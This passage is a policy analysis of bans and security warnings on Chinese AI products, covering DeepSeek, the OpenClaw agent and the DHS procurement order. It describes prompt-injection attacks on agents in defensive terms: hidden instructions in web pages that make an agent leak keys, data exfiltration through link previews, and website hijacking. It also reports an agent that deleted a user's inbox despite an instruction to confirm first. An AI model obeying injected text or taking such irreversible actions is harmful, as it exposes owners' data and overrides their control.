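Most of the evidence that made headlines in early 2025 does not apply to models that a public body runs locally, so Victoria's exemption for such models makes sense for those findings. It makes less sense for hijacking, which CAISI measured on locally run models.

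The harm hijacking can do depends on the model's permissions. If a civil servant pastes text into a chat window and the model has no tools, a hidden instruction can distort the answer but can't send out anyone's login codes. A rule that bars DeepSeek's models from use in agents but allows them in plain chat would fit this evidence better than a blanket ban on DeepSeek.

A model's vulnerability to jailbreaks is a poor reason to remove the app from government laptops. The danger is that criminals get help with their crimes, and removing the app doesn't stop them from downloading the weights. They don't even need a jailbreak, because CAISI notes that people who run open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts.

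### How probable the risk has to be

Officials rarely have certainty, so they need some idea of how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real risk. On average, doing nothing costs pM and acting costs (1 − p)F. Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

Suppose M is 9 in arbitrary units. A mistaken warning embarrasses the agency and wastes some administrators' time, so suppose its F is 1. A warning is then justified if p is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A mistaken ban takes a useful tool away from staff and customers away from the supplier, so suppose its F is 6. A ban is then justified if p is above 6/(6 + 9), or 0.4. An official who puts p at 0.25 should therefore issue a warning but not a ban.

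The rule is easy to misuse because it compares each measure only with doing nothing. Many people also ignore warnings, so using M = 9 for both measures wrongly assumes that a warning prevents as much harm as a ban. If it did, a ban would never be justified, since a warning causes a smaller loss when the alarm is false. Suppose instead that the warning prevents only 4 of the 9 units of harm and the ban prevents all 9. The warning is then justified if p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Replacing the warning with a ban adds 5 units to the loss from a false alarm and prevents 5 more units of harm, so it is justified only if p is above 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5. At 45%, a ban would still be better than doing nothing, but the warning would be better than the ban.

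M should therefore include only the harm that the measure would prevent, which depends on whether the measure targets the layer that contains the fault. If the fault is in DeepSeek's weights and staff use them through another company's product, banning DeepSeek's app prevents almost none of the harm. M is then close to zero, so only a probability close to 1 can justify the ban.

These costs are guesses, and M is usually the least reliable because it includes espionage that nobody may ever discover. An official can instead use the rule to calculate how large M would have to be to justify a ban. At a probability of 20%, a ban with an F of 6 is worthwhile only if M is above 24. People who disagree about a ban can then see whether they disagree about the evidence or the stakes.

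### Why a failed test may mean little

If a product fails a security test, the probability that it poses the risk depends partly on how common dangerous products are and how often harmless ones fail the same test.

In a hypothetical example, an agency tests 200 AI products, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones, which is 8. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 190 harmless ones, which is 9.5 on average. About 17.5 products fail in total, so the probability that a failed product is dangerous is 8/17.5, or about 46%. More than half of the products that fail are harmless, even though the test wrongly flags only 5% of harmless products.

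On the first set of costs above, 46% is just enough for a ban, but this result is sensitive to how often the test wrongly flags harmless products. If it flags 10% of them, 19 fail and the probability drops to 8/27, or about 30%, which supports a warning but not a ban. If it flags half of them, the probability is 8/103, or about 8%, which is too low even for a warning.

A fault that most products share is weak evidence that a particular one is dangerous. NowSecure remarks that many apps collect device data the way DeepSeek's does, and calls DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique". A product that gets a lot of attention is also tested more, so testers will find more failures in it than in an equally flawed product that nobody has examined. DeepSeek's app became the most popular on Apple's store on 25 January 2025, and security companies were publishing findings within two weeks.

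A second test can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 6.4 dangerous products and 0.5 harmless ones fail both, and the probability that a product failing both is dangerous rises to about 93%. But the second test has to address the doubtful part of the claim. The academics who checked Feroot's work confirmed that the code existed, which raised confidence in Feroot's competence. But neither they nor Feroot could confirm the doubtful part, that the code sent users' data to China Mobile.

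### Whether a domestic product would fail too

The simplest way to guard against a false alarm is to run the same test on comparable products that the government does not plan to restrict. If they also fail, the government needs either a measure that covers them too or a better reason to single out the one product.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison for chatbot websites in *Penny for Your Prompts*. In May 2026 they created accounts on 25 general-purpose chatbots, asked each about the weather and about finding a dentist, and recorded what the sites sent to advertising and analytics companies. DeepSeek's site sent ByteDance the user's email address and the title of the chat, in requests that shared an identifier ByteDance could use to link the two. Chatbots generate these titles from the user's prompt, so a title often reveals what the user asked.

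Thirteen of the 25 chatbots sent chat titles to outside trackers. ChatGPT sent them to Meta and Grok sent them to Google, until both sites removed the trackers. You.com, an American service, sent Google the full text of users' prompts. If the risk is that advertising companies learn what people ask chatbots, these findings don't justify singling out DeepSeek for a ban.

A defender of the ban would fairly answer that Google differs from ByteDance because the worry is access by the Chinese state. DeepSeek should then be compared with the other products that send data to ByteDance. Bekos and colleagues found that most of the leaked titles ByteDance received from general chatbots came from Kimi, and that Writesonic, a writing tool, and AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, sent ByteDance both chat titles and email addresses. A government that acts on this reasoning should look at those three products as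 well.

An earlier test found less data sharing by DeepSeek. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. DeepSeek's site exposed only a chat identifier, while Claude's and Mistral's sent users' names and email addresses to Intercom, an American customer-support company. Jazlan and colleagues used a single prompt and finished about a month before the other test, so either the method or a change to DeepSeek's site could explain the difference. Both teams tested only websites, not the mobile apps that most bans on government devices target.

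CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment also tested Chinese and American models under different conditions. It ran the Chinese models without any extra filters, as they would run if an organisation hosted them itself, and the closed American models with their developers' filters switched on. That comparison is reasonable for a buyer choosing between the two set-ups, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese weights are worse than American weights. CAISI warns that results might differ, especially on security, if the Chinese models were tested through their developers' own online services. The natural comparison for DeepSeek's weights is an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, run in the same way with the same permissions.

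*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems. An objection based on Chinese law applies to any of them that stores users' data in China, so a measure that names only DeepSeek needs another reason to single it out.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Some evidence has to stay private to be useful. CAISI keeps its hijacking test and one of its software engineering benchmarks private because a developer who could see the questions might train a model to pass them. The V4 evaluation suggests why this matters. V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, but it performed more like a model from eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private.

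Because the test is private, nobody outside CAISI can rerun it. CAISI partly makes up for this in two ways. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4's results, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public benchmark to rule out errors in its own set-up. Neither step would reveal a badly designed private test.

Classified intelligence is harder to assess. A government may know from an informant or an intercept that a supplier passes data to a spy agency, but publishing the details could expose the source. When a FASCSA order rests on non-public information, people outside the government cannot always tell whether that information is reliable intelligence or a rumour.

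Without exposing a source, an agency can usually say which layer the evidence concerns, whether anyone has observed the harm or only the opportunity for it, how confident its analysts are, and whether they examined comparable products equally closely. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check those statements against the file. Without such disclosure or review, another government should still give the claim some weight if the agency has a good record, because a government that ignores every secret claim will eventually miss a real threat. But it should give the claim less weight than a test it could repeat, since accepting every secret claim would mean adopting the agency's mistakes.

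Secrecy also makes faults harder to fix. DeepSeek could secure its database promptly because Wiz told the company where it was. When the evidence concerns a technical fault, the agency should at least consider telling the supplier privately, since a fix protects the many users not covered by a ban on government devices.

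## Writing a technical warning that users can act on

An agency with enough evidence against a product still has to tell users what to do about it. OpenClaw, the agent in the Belgian bulletin of February 2026, is a good case because Chinese authorities issued at least five warnings or guides about it in under seven weeks and also told some state employees not to install it.

### What OpenClaw does

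Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the agent in November 2025. According to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, users send the agent requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can compile research, draft emails and coordinate schedules.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces how OpenClaw handles a request. OpenClaw first checks that the sender is allowed to use the agent, and then a component called the gateway receives the message. The agent adds its memory of earlier conversations and the instructions from any installed add-ons, known as skills, and sends everything to a language model. If the model answers with a command, the gateway can forward it to a process on the user's machine, which runs it. According to OpenClaw's security policy, the sandbox,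 an isolated environment that would limit the damage from a bad command, is off by default.

An attacker may therefore not need a bug in the code. Putting text where the model will read it can be enough to misuse whatever the owner has given the agent access to. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight, Cruz gives the example of a mailbox, where an intruder could read the owner's emails and send new ones in the owner's name.

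### The Chinese warnings

The first warning came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which belongs to China's industry ministry. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that on 5 February the NVDB flagged high risks under default or improper settings and urged users to check their internet exposure, permissions and stored credentials. The warning came quickly, given that nine days earlier Bitsight had seen fewer than 1,000 installations on the public internet since the start of the year.

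CNCERT followed on 10 March with an advisory that called the default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). A day later NVDB published "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists the dos, which include using official updates and granting the agent as few privileges as possible. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* gives several of the don'ts, which tell users not to use copies from third-party mirrors, administrator accounts during installation, or skills that require passwords, and not to switch off the logs. NVDB had worked on the list with agent providers and security firms, which may be why the don'ts are concrete enough for a user to check each one in a minute or two.

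Also on 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices "in recent days" warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some of the notices may have gone out before CNCERT's advisory. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (The Star, 2026) carries the full report, which relies on anonymous sources. Heise's *AI bot hype in China* attributes the advice against installation to CNCERT as well, but CGTN's fuller account contains only advice on installing and running the agent safely.

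On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned about exposed installations. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines on 22 March, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

### The risks and their remedies

CNCERT's advisory covers four main risks (hidden instructions, mistaken deletions, malicious add-ons and known flaws in the software) and advises users to close off the management port. Some of its remedies help much more than others.

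Hidden instructions, which CAISI also used in its hijacking tests, are the hardest to deal with. In CNCERT's example, an attacker puts them in a web page to make the agent leak the user's keys. CNCERT recommends limiting OpenClaw's privileges, not storing keys in plain text, and running the agent in a container that separates it from the rest of the computer. These measures reduce the damage but don't stop the attack. OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection, the technical name for this attack, from the security reports the project accepts, so users shouldn't count on an update to solve it.

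A container also does little to protect data that the agent is supposed to handle. The Hacker News reports that the security company PromptArmor found that an attacker can manipulate an agent into writing a link that contains confidential data. When the chat app generates a preview of the link, it sends the data to the attacker before anybody clicks.

Because malicious add-ons can steal keys or install a back door, CNCERT advises users to install only verified add-ons from trusted channels. In its English summary, CGTN also tells users to "disable automatic updates" and, in the next sentence, to install updates promptly. The Hacker News explains that the first instruction applies only to skills and that users should keep the agent itself up to date. Readers of CGTN's summary could have turned off the agent's updates, which they needed most.

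CNCERT's remedies are weakest for mistaken deletions. It warned that the agent may misunderstand a request and delete emails or production data, but its closest remedies are isolation and a complete log of operations. A log doesn't restore what the agent deleted, and isolation can't protect a mailbox that the agent needs to reach. Telling the agent to ask first is also unreliable. Willison (2026) posted the account of a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their inbox. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) gives a better remedy. It recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions through controls in the system as well as instructions in the prompt.

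An exposed management port has a much simpler remedy. OpenClaw uses port 18789, and CNCERT advised users not to open it to the internet and to require authentication. Cruz explains that many people open it anyway because they want to reach their agent from anywhere, the set-up menu offers a mode that listens on every network connection, and a single setting removes the security check that would otherwise block them. Even then, OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

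"Require authentication" is too vague. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* is specific enough that someone who has never heard of a port could follow most of it. It gives a command to run and explains that "0.0.0.0:18789" in the output means the agent is listening on every network connection. It then gives the setting to change and specifies a random token of at least 32 characters.

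But the same checklist states that OpenClaw has no gateway authentication by default, and Cui reports a similar statement from the Ministry of Public Security's centre. According to Cruz, the first release under the name OpenClaw, at the end of January, had already removed the option of running without a password or token. The two warnings may describe older versions, or set-ups in which other software bypasses authentication. Without a version number, a user can't tell whether the warning applies.

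### Safe configuration or a flat ban

Users can follow configuration advice only if they know how to configure the software. Cruz quotes Steinberger himself as writing that "most non-techies should not install this". Staff need no technical skill to follow a flat ban, and an employer can check compliance by looking for the program.

The Chinese notices varied in strictness. Some barred employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network, and one of Bloomberg's sources said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required approval before use. Several told staff to report existing installations for a security check and possible removal. This may be the most useful instruction, because it gives the employer a list of what is already running.

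A ban seems reasonable for a bank's office computers, because the data is sensitive and few employees need an agent that can run commands. It does more harm to teams with a real use for the agent. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that some brokerages were trying OpenClaw for organising data and automating research. A ban may also push people to use the agent on a private computer that the employer can't inspect.

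The guidelines of 22 March are somewhere in between. They advise individuals to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine or container, to keep it off everyday work computers, and to keep private data out of it. An office could turn this advice into a simple rule for staff and still let its technical team experiment.

Local governments were meanwhile offering subsidies for building on OpenClaw. Liao and Chen report that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in computing vouchers, and that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. Tom's Hardware describes Longgang's policy as a draft and reports a figure of 2 million yuan for app development, which may be a separate item in the same policy. On 11 March, the day NVDB published its dos and don'ts, a national supercomputing platform announced 10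 million free tokens for each OpenClaw user, according to Caixin Global.

A district can fund a start-up while a bank keeps the agent off its office computers, so these policies don't strictly contradict each other, but they push everyone else in opposite directions. A company that could get a voucher worth millions had a good reason to install the agent before reading the security advice. Hefei and Longgang could have reduced the conflict by paying only for projects that followed CNCERT's advice.

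### Western Australia's bulletin

WASOC took the opposite approach to CNCERT. Its bulletin, whose number suggests a date of 9 March, names flaws and a version but gives no advice on configuration. It sets the version cut-off too early for one of the six flaws. A bigger problem is that the description and the version number seem to belong to different flaws.

WASOC describes a flaw that let malicious websites hijack a developer's agent without any user interaction. This matches ClawJacked, which Oasis Security disclosed in late February. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developer only had to visit the attacker's website for the attack to work, even if the gateway accepted only local connections and had a password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking*, Oasis urged users to update to version 2026.2.25 or later.

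Version 2026.1.29 fixed CVE-2026-25253, the earlier flaw from the Belgian bulletin, as University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* correctly states. The two flaws are easy to confuse because both let a web page take over the agent. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* gives ClawJacked the earlier flaw's CVE number. WASOC may have relied on a similar report, but this is a guess. A user with a mid-February release could have read WASOC's bulletin, seen that their version was newer than 2026.1.29, and left ClawJacked unpatched.

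The bulletin also doesn't mention that, according to GitLab's advisory database, CVE-2026-28446, the flaw with the later cut-off, affects only people who have installed and enabled an extension for voice calls. GitLab lists the fix in version 2026.2.2, while *CVE-2026-28446* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists only versions before 2026.2.1 as affected. When databases differ, a warning should name the later version, since an unnecessary update takes little effort.

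WASOC's bulletin links to a site ending in .net for the vendor's instructions, but the OpenClaw account on GitHub, where the developers publish the code, identifies a similar name ending in .ai as the project's website. It is unclear who runs the .net site, and it may be harmless. Still, a government shouldn't send administrators to an unofficial site for a security fix, especially when criminals were imitating this product. URLhaus, a database of addresses that spread malware, lists an OpenClaw lookalike registered on 3 March, six days before the bulletin's apparent date. The Hacker News also reports that a fake installer became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search results for OpenClaw on Windows.

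Even a correct version number goes out of date quickly. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April, or about six a day. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by 15 May. Many of these flaws are minor, and the number partly reflects how many researchers were looking. But a bulletin that names a safe version may need correcting within days, while advice to keep the port closed and privileges low should last much longer.

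Users needed advice on both configuration and updates. A developer who followed CNCERT's advice on ports and passwords would still have been vulnerable to ClawJacked until they updated, and someone with the latest version could still have exposed their agent to the internet with a one-letter password.

### Whether the warnings reduced exposure

Several companies have counted OpenClaw installations that anyone can reach over the internet, and their results differ enormously.

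| Period in 2026 | Source of the count | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 in total |
| February | SecurityScorecard, early count | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, peak | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys data | 63,070 |

The early SecurityScorecard count comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compares the February peak with the March figure and finds a fall of about 53%, which it attributes to public scrutiny, repeated warnings and changes by operators. But the two figures come from different scanners. Measured against the January count in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, exposure nearly tripled over the same two months. That comparison isn't sound either,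 because Censys's January search covered only pages under the product's two earlier names. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of a far higher total, more than 500,000 exposed installations, with over 15,000 of them directly exploitable.

None of these counts separates the effect of the warnings from the effects of new releases or declining interest. Installations also come and go on their own. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) spent a year tracking exposed servers that run Ollama, a program for hosting language models, and found that about 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared every day. An installation also drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, even if the agent is still outdated. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations in its early count vulnerable, but there is no later figure from the same method to compare this with.

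The best evidence that Chinese users reacted is anecdotal. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale platforms began offering to remove OpenClaw for a fee. Some users evidently wanted to get rid of it, though nobody knows how many. On 31 March, three weeks after CNCERT's advisory, about half of the 63,070 exposed installations were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, so many operators there had not followed the advisory's most basic instruction.

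### What a usable warning contains

A user needs a warning to state the affected versions, the conditions under which the flaw matters, the action to take, the deadline for taking it, and the date on which the agency will review the warning. CGTN's account of CNCERT's advisory lists many actions but no version or deadline. WASOC's bulletin gives a version, but it is the wrong one for the flaw it describes. Here is how WASOC could have written the part about ClawJacked on 9 March.

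| Element | WASOC's bulletin | A more usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Before 2026.1.29 | Before 2026.2.25 |
| Condition | None | Any machine with both OpenClaw and a web browser, even if the gateway is local and has a password |
| Action | Follow the vendor's instructions, with a link to an unofficial site | Install the latest release from the project's own site, then remove any connected device you don't recognise |
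| Deadline | "Within expected timeframes", with a pointer to a separate patching policy | 12 March; if you can't update by then, switch the agent off |
| Review | None | 16 March, or earlier if a new critical flaw appears |

The second half of the action matters because an attacker who used ClawJacked could register as a trusted device without the owner noticing, and updating might not remove that device. The three-day deadline is a judgment, but a short deadline makes sense when visiting a website is enough to expose a user to the attack and the details are already public. For most readers the deadline is advice, and the fallback gives them something safe to do if they miss it.

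A review after one week makes sense because, at six new advisories a day, there would be about 40 by then, and one of them could easily change the version line. Advice on configuration also needs a review date, though a later one. The Chinese warnings that said OpenClaw had no authentication by default could have been right in mid-January and wrong by March.

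## Drafting a procurement ban

Officials have to obey a ban, so its drafter must specify exactly what it prohibits. The DHS order of July 2026 covers at least DeepSeek's app and hosted service. It may also cover DeepSeek's model weights when they run on an American server, and the many products that other companies have built on those weights, but that depends on a phrase DHS did not define.

### How a FASCSA order comes about

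FASCSA grew out of the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The Federal Acquisition Security Council reviews suppliers under the law and can recommend exclusion, removal or both, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Exclusion bars agencies from buying the product, and removal requires them to take out or replace what they already have.

Any agency can start a case. Under federal purchasing rules, as published by the Department of Energy (2026), an agency must share what it knows with the Council once it has a reasonable basis to conclude that a substantial supply chain risk exists. If the Council recommends an order, the law requires it to identify the supplier or product, summarise the risk, and explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough.

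The Council then sends the supplier a notice with the criteria it used and as much of the evidence as secrecy allows. The supplier has 30 days to argue against the recommendation. The notice stays confidential until an official issues an order, and even then it can remain the only statement of reasons. For example, the public listing of the order against Acronis, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, gives no reasons and refers to the notice Acronis had received.

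DHS, the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence then decide, separately or together. After a joint order, the agencies that run the large shared purchasing contracts must also remove the product from those contracts. The official who issued an order must review it at least once a year.

A supplier has 60 days from notification to challenge an order, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear the case. The court can strike down an order that is arbitrary, breaches the constitution or lacks substantial support in the record. The judges may read classified evidence that the supplier never sees. Suppliers are unlikely to win easily, since the same court has backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes that decision as based on a broad reading of FASCSA.

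A standard contract clause applies the bans to contractors. A rule published on GovInfo, the government's document site, put the clause into new solicitations from 4 December 2023 and gave contracting officers six months to add it to certain existing contracts. Under that version, a contractor may not supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract. It must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months, and if it finds that it has supplied or used a banned product, it must report this within three business days. An order that appears after the solicitation binds the contractor only once the contracting officer adds it to the contract.

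When a contractor searches for banned products, it only has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already holds, and doesn't have to commission an audit. That limit is sensible for backup software, which has its maker's name on it, but it may mean that nobody ever discovers a banned language model three suppliers down the chain.

DHS and other agencies have since adopted a shorter version of the purchasing rules, which merges 14 security provisions and clauses into four. This makes the duties easier to find but doesn't clarify what they mean.

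### What counts as a supply chain risk

Under the statute, a supply chain risk is roughly the risk that somebody will tamper with a product, or extract data through it, to spy on its users, disrupt it, or manipulate how it works or the information it handles. The tampering can happen at any stage from design to disposal.

An official only has to show that someone may do this, not that anyone has. But the definition does seem to require a person acting on purpose, so DeepSeek's carelessness in leaving device data unencrypted doesn't fit well on its own. It fits once the official adds that a spy on the same network could exploit it. The argument about Chinese law fits more easily, because the worry is that the authorities would extract data deliberately.

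The same definition applies to a separate power in section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without a Council recommendation. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer make a joint recommendation, and the supplier gets 30 days to respond. The agency head then finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also notify Congress. In urgent cases, the agency head can act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

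Section 4713 suits an agency with a problem in a particular purchase, while a FASCSA order suits a product that many agencies might have. A drafter using section 4713 can also describe the banned item far more precisely, because the agency has the contract in front of it, whereas a FASCSA order has to work for agencies whose systems the drafter has never seen.

### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 after the Council recommended it. Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's role as host. In the order's summary of risks, which Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS notes that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives cyber and intelligence agencies broad access to private companies' infrastructure, and that users hand over personal information when they create an account on a DeepSeek-hosted service. Prompts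 from government employees or vendors could therefore give China "actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs."

One reason concerns the app. DHS cites research, including NowSecure's analysis, that found critical vulnerabilities in the iOS version. Another concerns the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS claims only that this is possible. The worry has some basis, because some older file formats for models can hide a program that runs when someone opens the file. An agency can deal with that by requiring formats that store only numbers. A model that follows hidden instructions is a more serious problem, and CAISI had measured that in DeepSeek's earlier models.

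The order applies to federal civilian agencies, except for their national security systems and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove these products from their systems, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

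Reports give different dates for the DeepSeek order. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* for the news site CyberScoop, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. But the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, includes the signed order as an appendix, and The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) reports that the appendix is dated 24 July. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) and Bot Mutiny also give 24 July as the original release date. The signed order should settle the date as 24 July.

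The government filed the notice for public inspection on 19 October and formally published it the next day. By then the order was 87 days old. An agency that wanted an exception had to ask in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", and 60 days from 24 July is 22 September. The window had therefore closed almost four weeks before outsiders could read that it existed. (If Johnson's date were right, it would have closed on 25 August.)

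The agencies presumably received the order in July, so they may have had their full 60 days. The suppliers of third-party products probably did not know about it. A company that sells an agency a search tool built on DeepSeek's weights could have told the agency in August that the tool was affected, and the agency could have asked for an exception. But the company had no reason to raise the issue before October. Johnson's account understates the problem because it says agencies submit a request 60 days in advance, which they could do at any time, whereas the order itself sets a deadline that has passed.

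To get an exception, an agency must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function or to the national interest, and list any other safeguards it proposes. CISA decides whether to grant the exception. An agency that discovers in November that one of its products runs on a DeepSeek model has no obvious way to request one, unless CISA accepts late requests.

The order also sets no deadline for completing removal. Agencies must remove the products "immediately" or seek an exception, but DHS plainly expected a delay, because it encourages agencies to monitor traffic and improve logging until removal is complete. An inspector can't easily tell whether an agency that finished in week ten acted immediately. The Kaspersky directive at least set a deadline for each step.

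A better order would set different deadlines for different layers. Blocking DeepSeek's app and web addresses takes an IT department perhaps a day. Finding out which of several hundred suppliers use a DeepSeek model could easily take months, and an agency told to do both immediately will probably do only the first and report that it has complied.

### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

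DHS had a good reason to include third-party products, because omitting them had left a gap in the Kaspersky directive. But "implementation" has no settled meaning here. It could mean a running copy of DeepSeek's service, a copy of the model on anyone's servers, or, as programmers often use the word, the code that puts a method into practice.

| Case | Does the order cover it? | Do DHS's reasons apply? |
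|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app on an agency phone | Yes, as DeepSeek's own product | Yes, nearly all of them |
| DeepSeek's paid interface, used directly or inside another company's product | Yes | Mostly, since prompts still go to DeepSeek's servers |
| DeepSeek's weights on American servers | Probably | Only the fear of malware or flaws in the model |
| A product built on a model derived from DeepSeek's weights | Unclear | The same fear, weaker the more the model has changed |

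The app is easy, because the removal half of the order catches even free copies that nobody procured.

DeepSeek's paid interface (API) lets another company's program send it text and get an answer back. If an agency buys a translation tool that does this, the tool is a third-party product on any reading of the phrase. Prompts still reach China, so the main reason for the ban applies in full, although DeepSeek may never learn which employee typed them. The ban is hard to apply in practice because some products send each request to whichever model is cheapest at that moment, so the tool might use DeepSeek one day and an American model the next.

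The order appears to cover DeepSeek's weights even when they run on American servers. DeepSeek made the weights, so they look like a DeepSeek product, and a cloud service that runs them looks like a third-party service that uses a DeepSeek implementation. Most lawyers would probably advise an agency to remove both. But most of DHS's reasons no longer apply when DeepSeek isn't the host. The Dispute Index similarly observes that the order reaches further than its discussion of hosted services. This breadth is awkward because the Council must consider less intrusive measures, and running the weights on an American host is an obvious one.

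Derived models are harder still. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Nearly everything in that model came from DeepSeek, so "developed using" describes it well. The phrase would describe Microsoft's tuned version of V4 just as well.

A company can also train a different model on DeepSeek's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek itself used R1's output to train smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Those models carry DeepSeek's name, so the order covers them as DeepSeek products. If an American start-up did the same with its own copy of Llama, its model would contain no DeepSeek weights and send no data to China, but in ordinary English the start-up would still have developed it using DeepSeek.

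If "implementation" is read literally in the programmers' sense, the order could cover even an American model that an American company runs with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. DeepSeek has published code that makes large models run faster, and vLLM can use some of it, so the service could count as developed using a DeepSeek implementation. DHS almost certainly didn't intend this, but the order takes effect immediately and doesn't define the term, so agency lawyers have to decide how far it reaches.

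One can defend the vagueness, since a supplier can see exactly how to avoid a precise definition and DHS could not foresee every way of repackaging a model. That argument would be stronger if someone answered agencies' questions in public. CISA must in effect interpret the phrase when it rules on exceptions, but it hears only from agencies that think they are covered. Two agencies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same product without either learning of the other's.

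### How other drafters worded their bans

Australia's February 2025 direction covers DeepSeek's products, applications and web services. The Japan Times (2025) reported that removal took effect immediately and that the minister, Tony Burke, relied on a threat assessment by the intelligence agencies.

That wording covers the app and the paid interface. It has no phrase like "developed using", so another company's product isn't covered unless the weights inside it count as a DeepSeek "product", which they might. Victoria evidently thought this point needed an answer, since its guideline expressly exempts models that a public body runs locally. Australia's drafters were working two weeks after R1's release, when few commercial products ran on DeepSeek's weights, so the omission probably mattered less then than it would now.

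The American statute on intelligence systems is narrower. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* defines the banned item as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days from enactment in December 2025, until mid-February 2026, to write standards requiring its removal. Those standards must include exceptions for national security and research, with safeguards for anyone who uses an exception.

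Section 6604 doesn't mention the company or the weights. It arguably doesn't cover the paid interface either, because that service existed alongside the app and so isn't its successor. This is an odd result for intelligence agencies. Many classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so the app couldn't reach China from them anyway. The only DeepSeek product that would work on such a network is a local copy of the weights, which the statute doesn't clearly cover.

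The statute and the DHS order also leave a gap. A civilian department outside the intelligence community may run its own national security systems. The DHS order excludes those systems, and section 6604 applies only to systems run by or for intelligence agencies. Under FASCSA, most of the remaining systems fall to the Secretary of Defense.

The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bans all applications developed by DeepSeek from equipment the state owns or leases, and gave employees and contractors until 12 February 2025 to delete them. It also forbids anyone to use these applications over the state's wireless networks. As written, this includes visitors using their own phones.

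| Ban | What it names | Other companies' products | Contractors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | DeepSeek, its affiliates and all their products | Those "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Through a clause in their contracts | Immediately, with no end date |
| Australia's direction | DeepSeek's products, applications and web services | Not named | Binds the heads of federal bodies | Immediately |
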